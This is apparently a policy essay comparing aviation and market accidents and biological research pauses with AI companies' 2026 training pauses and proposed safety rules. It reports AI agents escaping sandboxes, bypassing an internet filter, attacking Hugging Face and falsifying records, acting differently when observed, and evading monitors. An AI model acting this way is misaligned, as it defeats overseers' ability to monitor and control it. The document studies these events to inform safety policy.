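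The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia replaced one sensor with a refurbished one that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the control MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches.

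The next day's crew did not have this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as they tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft began giving false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight.

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or with airlines. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and an alert meant to warn them when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft.

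Certification should have caught these problems. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA examined it less closely. The FAA also relied on authorised Boeing employees to do some of its work. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but he did not report these to the FAA.

Boeing had a chief engineer on the project by August 2011, more than five years before the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says competition with Airbus put pressure on Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, but the process still took years and did not expose a fault that one employee had already noticed. The aircraft then stayed in service for more than four months after the first crash. These are reasons to doubt that extra time makes a system safe if people with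 the relevant information don't share it.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports their conclusion that Boeing's part alone would not have caused it. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

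### Why flying is still very safe

Commercial aviation is heavily automated, yet it has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), put the worldwide risk of death at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018 to 2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. The 2018 to 2022 figure includes the deaths in both 737 MAX crashes.

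One reason is that people in aviation report mistakes before they become accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and controllers can report errors, usually with some protection from punishment. The Lion Air captain's log was incomplete, and a full report might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

Regulators have also expanded what airlines may do as evidence of reliability has accumulated. The FAA once required most twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. It extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988 for airlines and aircraft that had shown sufficient reliability. Airlines had to wait for the benefits of the new engines, but they still got most of them.

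We can't attribute the whole improvement to caution, because engines, weather forecasts and training also got better, and automation itself prevents some accidents. Gradual approval also has a weakness: if reviewers look mainly at what has changed, small changes can add up to a design that nobody would have approved from scratch. The FAA approved the 737 MAX under an amended certificate, as the twelfth variation on an aircraft it first certified in 1967.

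### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so each fault leads to the next before anyone can intervene. More safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

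The Flash Crash fits this pattern well, because dozens of firms had reasonable safeguards that together left shares without buyers. MCAS fits in part, because Boeing added it to correct a handling problem and it created a worse one. Knight Capital fits poorly, because a second technician could have prevented the accident by checking eight servers.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, a group at Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck with little time to correct an error. They do this through constant training, several people watching the same operation, and a rule that even a junior sailor can stop a landing. OpenAI's staff did roughly the opposite when they let the hacking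 test continue after the June alert.

Critics reply that the Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near-accidents that he largely sided with Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because his supporters can always say that a system with a good record has not had its accident yet.

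For AI companies, Perrow's theory suggests loosening the coupling, for example by slowing agents down or keeping them from sharing a software store. The Berkeley research suggests that people can run a fast system safely if they practise enough and pay for overlapping checks. But carrier crews repeat much the same operation thousands of times, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so experience with one model may not prepare staff for the next. That is a reason for a slower pace even if the Berkeley theory is right.

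### Faulty rules and misaligned aims

All three systems followed faulty rules and had no aims of their own. The selling algorithm had no reason to avoid the exchange's safeguard, and Knight's system reported its own error 97 times. A misaligned AI trying to keep trading might learn that a 10 percent move triggers a pause and keep the move to 9 percent. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their records, a problem investigators of the earlier cases did not face.

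The comparison can also make AI look worse than it is. A program following a fixed rule continues even when the rule no longer makes sense, while an AI model might notice that a market had run out of buyers and ask its user whether to continue. The earlier failures did limited damage to the wider system. Markets recovered within the hour and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades, though the plane crashes were irreversible.

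MCAS looked most like it was resisting correction, because it pushed the nose down again each time the pilots raised it. But it was only responding to a false sensor reading and could not anticipate what the pilots would do. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and MCAS had no way to restore it.

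## Cases in which research or release was slowed

Regulators had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX. The biologists who gave up some of their own experiments in 1974 had no such power over one another, yet their moratorium held, and people who want to slow AI still cite it. Whether it is a good precedent depends on which experiments stopped, who could enforce the pause, how people used the time and what they lost by pausing.

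### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread.

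In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued. Nobody could enforce the request, but a biologist who ignored it would have risked their reputation and perhaps a grant. Berg later said that researchers everywhere had observed it.

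In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders.

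The moratorium lasted about seven months and did little to hold up research, but the rules that followed were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team working on the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the rules required a more secure laboratory than it had at home. By then the NIH was starting to relax the rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

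The pause may not have prevented a disaster, because the danger may never have existed. Conditions for a pause were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the first biotechnology companies were only just forming. Critics complained that the scientists had kept the decision to themselves to avoid outside regulation, and people now make a similar complaint about AI companies.

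### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists study how a virus might evolve by giving it new abilities. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 but kept it for a year.

The US government went further in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. It stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them. It also asked scientists already funded for such experiments to pause that work voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects, and the NIH later exempted around half of them, including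 several on MERS.

The government could enforce this pause on laboratories it funded, but not on foreign or privately funded ones. During the pause, it commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and designed a review process. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a rule requiring a panel to review such experiments before the department funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, which critics took as a sign that the rule was too narrow.

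Both biological pauses ended with a rule for deciding which experiments could go ahead. Apart from the weakened bacteria, neither pause made the organisms safer. The pauses' method of enforcement would be hard to copy for AI because the leading AI companies do not depend on one public funder that can stop paying.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if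 the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped training, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

Amodei objects that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying, because they could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking.

This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for the other measures the signatories wanted. Training auditors, securing laboratories and giving regulators legal powers can all be done before a dangerous model exists. Scientists at Asilomar similarly wrote rules for organisms that nobody had yet made.

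Six months of rule-writing in 2023 could easily have produced rules that dealt mainly with the release of finished models. Altman said in September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that the safety frameworks companies wrote in earlier years had this focus. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so such rules might not have covered it.

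### OpenAI's pause in August

The first large pauses by AI companies came three years later and were self-imposed. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all research-cluster work in which a leading model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then decided case by case what else could resume.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August,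 according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's reasons for the pause were the attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. In a social media post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

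The company used the time mostly for security. It built stronger sandboxes, tightened its network security and removed shared services that agents might exploit. Previously, it had monitored only the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It also began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training, for example by rewarding models for honesty about their own actions.

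OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused great cost and delays, but did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company with a fixed budget can therefore do about 17 percent fewer monitored runs, and this slowdown is permanent, unlike the two-week pause.

Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later releases. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement.

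OpenAI also slowed work outside research. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could secure its systems.

### The wider pause in September

The September pause was wider and shorter. It followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences further. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, even though the model's training had already penalised the behaviour.

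Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the first run, and news of it came out by 25 September. Most of the work may therefore have stopped for between six and 11 days. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that training had resumed.

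During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems, reach the internet and communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors noticing, which does not mean that no route existed.

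People outside OpenAI also benefited. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool in widely used web software, that could have let attackers run their own code. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

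METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an outside trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

### A shelved release

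OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says it followed concerns from OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

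Shelving a release protects customers but leaves the model inside the company, where this year's known escapes from OpenAI took place. It also may not slow development much. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delay

Anthropic also slowed down in the summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It had also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that ends a task if a model seems to be trying to escape.

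Anthropic's largest step came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the delay was at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He still called a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits of AI would be great.

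Smaller research projects have continued, but Amodei acknowledges in his notes that they make up for only some of the lost time (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). The delay therefore slows one very large project while most of the company keeps working.

The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run the models, and that more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access, partly to make the models harder to steal. It is also reviewing its training environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

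Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety research if it judges this safe. Amodei thinks even a short wait keeps developers from immediately using a new model to build its successor, and gives people time to study it first. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the difference between 14 days and what Amodei wants as a sign of commercial pressure.

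The wait by itself would not slow research much. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one. A company that keeps using the old model for 14 days loses a little over two days of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses about 15. The main benefit of waiting would have to come from what people learn about the new model in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests but too short to find a fault that takes months to appear.

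Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Delaying internal use addresses a danger that delaying release does not, because a model can help build its successor or attack the company's systems before it is released.

### How long six weeks is

Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week standstill at Anthropic would use up almost half of a three-month lead, 23 percent of a six-month lead, or 12 percent of a 12-month lead. These are upper limits, because rivals might also slow down and Anthropic might make some progress during the delay.

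The delay looks smaller when compared with the pace of research. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. In November, after reviewing the company's data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the change to help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old rate.

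The table compares the cases by length, enforcement and cost.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Who could enforce it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | About 7 months | Nobody, but peers watched | Some delayed experiments |
| Virus research, 2014 | New federal funding | 38 months | The US government | About 20 projects affected, half later exempt |
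| Open letter, 2023 | Nothing | – | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, tests and tool use of top models | At most 11 days | OpenAI | One model abandoned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A planned release | October release dropped | OpenAI | Lost sales, no figure |
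| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments; outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Anthropic | No figure |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic | Part of its lead |

The AI pauses are much shorter than the biological ones, and only the company concerned could enforce them. They are evidence that a company will voluntarily stop for days or weeks, but they provide little evidence about the year-long pause that Gan models.

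### What rivals did meanwhile

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the summer of 2026 to a yellow-flag period in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But Siegler points out that AI companies have no formal agreement to slow down.

AI companies continued to overtake one another. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google's Gemini 4 releases continued until 18 November, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay.

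Meta's record on slowing down is mixed. In August, the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company with OpenAI. A month later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

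OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman used this to argue for common standards, under which a cautious company would not fall behind. The disadvantage is plausible, but OpenAI did not quantify it, and the rivals' releases are poor evidence of its size. Companies plan releases months ahead, so Google would probably have announced Argon even if OpenAI had not paused.

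Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. The essay announcing it also described how quickly Claude was helping the company write its own software, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### Did any model become safer?

Nobody has shown that a pause in 2026 made a model less likely to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Companies have described their security work in the most detail, and a better sandbox limits what a misaligned model can reach without changing its aims. Security work is still useful, since better checks would probably have prevented the July attack.

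The figure of 18,000 security issues is hard to interpret. Most could be trivial, such as an old password on an unused machine, or a few hundred could be serious. A company with more thorough scanners will also find more issues. A more useful measure would be how often the same capable agent, given the same time limit, could break out before and after the repairs.

For alignment, researchers could train two models of similar ability, one with the old methods and one with the new, and compare how often each goes beyond its task. AISI could use the simulation in which it tested GPT-6 Astra, since it already has that model's results. Anthropic can't make this comparison yet, because its changes to training environments and data are meant for a model whose pretraining hasn't begun.

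A few months without a serious escape would not prove much. If such escapes happened at random, about once a month on average, a company would still go two months without one about 14 percent of the time.

In Gan's model, a pause lowers the risk far more if the freed compute goes to safety research than if it goes to customers. OpenAI said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, but did not say how much compute that work received. The reports of Anthropic's delay give the number of staff who have moved, but staff can run few experiments without compute.

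### Do pauses serve the leading firms?

Siegler lists three cynical explanations for the August pauses. The companies may want to keep competitors from following them, to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or to hide that they have run out of computing capacity. He also allows that they may simply be frightened by what their models do.

A wish to hold back competitors explains some of what the companies have done, but not all of it. If every company stops for six months, the one that was two months ahead keeps its lead, and a new competitor loses half a year in which it could have caught up. A leading firm can therefore gain from a pause that binds everyone, but it loses ground if it pauses alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Self-interest explains their calls for common rules better than it explains the pauses themselves, though a firm that feared its own models would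 also call for common rules.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, just as a compute shortage caused by demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI was also losing money, with a reported operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, up from $9.3 billion in the first. A pause in training would free chips for paying customers, but it would also delay the models that are supposed to earn the money back.

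The spending explanation fits Anthropic's timing less well, because the company announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. But the training run had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided to postpone it before the share sale.

Some of what OpenAI did is hard to explain as marketing, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a more flattering story. OpenAI published an embarrassing account of how its agent had escaped, said that its safety argument for the run had rested on a false assumption, and threw away the model.

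A pause can be useful even if the motives for it were mixed, since a flaw that OpenAI repaired in September is fixed regardless of why the company paused. Motives matter more for predicting what companies will do next, because a firm that slows down when it is short of chips or cash may not slow down when it has plenty of both and a rival is about to overtake it.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused for safety or for another reason. Commenters quoted by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had finished its security work. One suggested that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly. Someone with access to the company's records could check this by looking at how the run was going before it stopped. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR independently assess its models and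 safety practices, so METR may be able to do this if Anthropic extends its delay beyond January.

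## Rules that make further capability depend on safety

In January 2027 Anthropic will decide whether its safety work has gone well enough to start training its next model. Anthropic chose that condition itself and will also judge whether it has met it. Companies, researchers and governments have written or proposed many similar rules that require a developer to meet some safety condition in order to build or use a stronger model.

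Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance how long a pause should last. A company loses little time if safety research goes well and waits longer if it goes badly. A company that wants to move on therefore has a reason to spend money on safety, but also a reason to exaggerate how safe its models are. A rule has to specify what triggers it, what a developer must show, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the evidence is poor.

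### What companies have promised

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that require stricter safeguards. Anthropic originally pledged to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

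The change matters most when companies are closely matched, which is also when a race is most likely to make them careless. Anthropic could now find its safeguards inadequate and continue anyway, although it has since voluntarily delayed its next model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision. Since 2025 the framework has also said that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, criticises this clause. A single careless competitor could weaken both policies at once, by giving OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements and by catching up with Anthropic,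 which would free Anthropic from any need to pause.

According to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. This evidence would have blocked the release under a rule that required the company to show that its model was safe, but not under one that required someone else to show that it was dangerous.

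In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal would move the check from release to training, where several of this year's escapes began. But OpenAI already had a safety argument for the run it abandoned that month, and that argument turned out to be wrong. A safety case is much more useful if someone outside the team tries to find flaws in it.

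Companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, and in September the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR estimated in November that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seems to have been crossed already. Anthropic could disagree in good faith because METR's range includes speeds well below double, and the policy gives Anthropic the decision.

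### Amodei's five principles

Amodei now wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. In June he called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law.

Under the first, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Each company would have to give embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A waiting period would limit how soon a much stronger model could help build its successor.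 The government could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The requirements for training and internal use matter because a law that covered only finished products would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says companies that obey the law should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that mandatory tests would have much effect, since the major companies already test their models before release. Requiring a test changes little unless the law specifies which results would block a model's release.

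### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 15 January 2027. The model could start helping to build its successor on 29 January under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, on 16 March under a 60-day wait, or on 15 April under a 90-day wait.

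The time between models can be about as short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and Fable 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a gap of 61 to 90 days. If the successor in the example were ready after 75 days, on 31 March, the January model could work on it for 61 days under a 14-day wait but only 15 days under a 60-day wait. Under a 90-day wait, it could help only with the model after that.

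Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends. The wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a small update such as Fable 5.2 might not have. Larger generations tend to be further apart. If a company took a year between them, a 90-day wait would cover only about a quarter of the gap. A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count, unless the law measured the total improvement since the last wait.

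Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the idea but calculates that it would delay automation only briefly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027. In his group's model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model than a six-week delay to pretraining, because other research continues while pretraining is delayed. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

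The rule would also need someone to decide what counts as using a model to improve its successor. Fixing a bug in training software probably counts. Testing whether the new model lies to its users might be safety research, but the results could also make the next model more useful. If the law exempts safety research, companies will have a reason to call more of their work safety research.

### Limits measured by perplexity

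On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The second would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though society could raise the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

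The second principle applies even to aligned AI. Altman and Brockman think that humans might be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Their rule could hold back such a system, which a rule requiring only proof of alignment would allow.

They want to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that could come next. To score it, researchers take the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

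log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published scores for the company's models. The table uses the scores in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts them into the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

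| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This supports setting a limit on a general measure, because a limit on hacking ability alone would not catch an ability that nobody had thought of.

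Pachocki also lists perplexity's weaknesses, as quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular useful or dangerous task. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. The most serious weakness for regulation is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning made models much more capable without improving their scores, so a company that reached a perplexity limit could keep strengthening its model in other ways. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

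*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a person at METR who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute. As algorithms become more efficient, companies can train a stronger model with the same compute, and a limit on compute would miss this.

Altman and Brockman want monitorability to be the test for the first threshold. Pachocki suggests, as an example, that developers should first have a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. This addresses the decline OpenAI has reported in its own models. But a developer could monitor a model well and still have no time to act on the findings.

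Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI was more definite about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested capping annual growth in frontier capability and creating an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

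### Rules that do not rely on a company's word

The AI Futures Project offers four options for the United States, listed in the order it would usually introduce them, though it would choose only one of the middle two. Gan's model compares simplified versions of most of these options, but the details matter for enforcement.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. A rule could require a company to use all its compute to serve customers, leaving none for training.

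Another option is to make companies reserve compute, for example at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A company that now uses half its compute to make models more capable would have to cut that share by 90 percent. To stop companies from disguising other work as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that cheated would then pay for research that its competitors got free. Researchers may avoid working with their company's most realistic models if they have to publish everything, so the group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent while it learned how much secrecy to allow.

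A third option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training on 15 January could then be used for research from 15 October. This rule would slow companies most if AI was greatly speeding up their research, and hardly at all if sceptics are right that AI is not doing so.

The last option is a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project's example allows each of three companies about a 1 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover per month, for a combined risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

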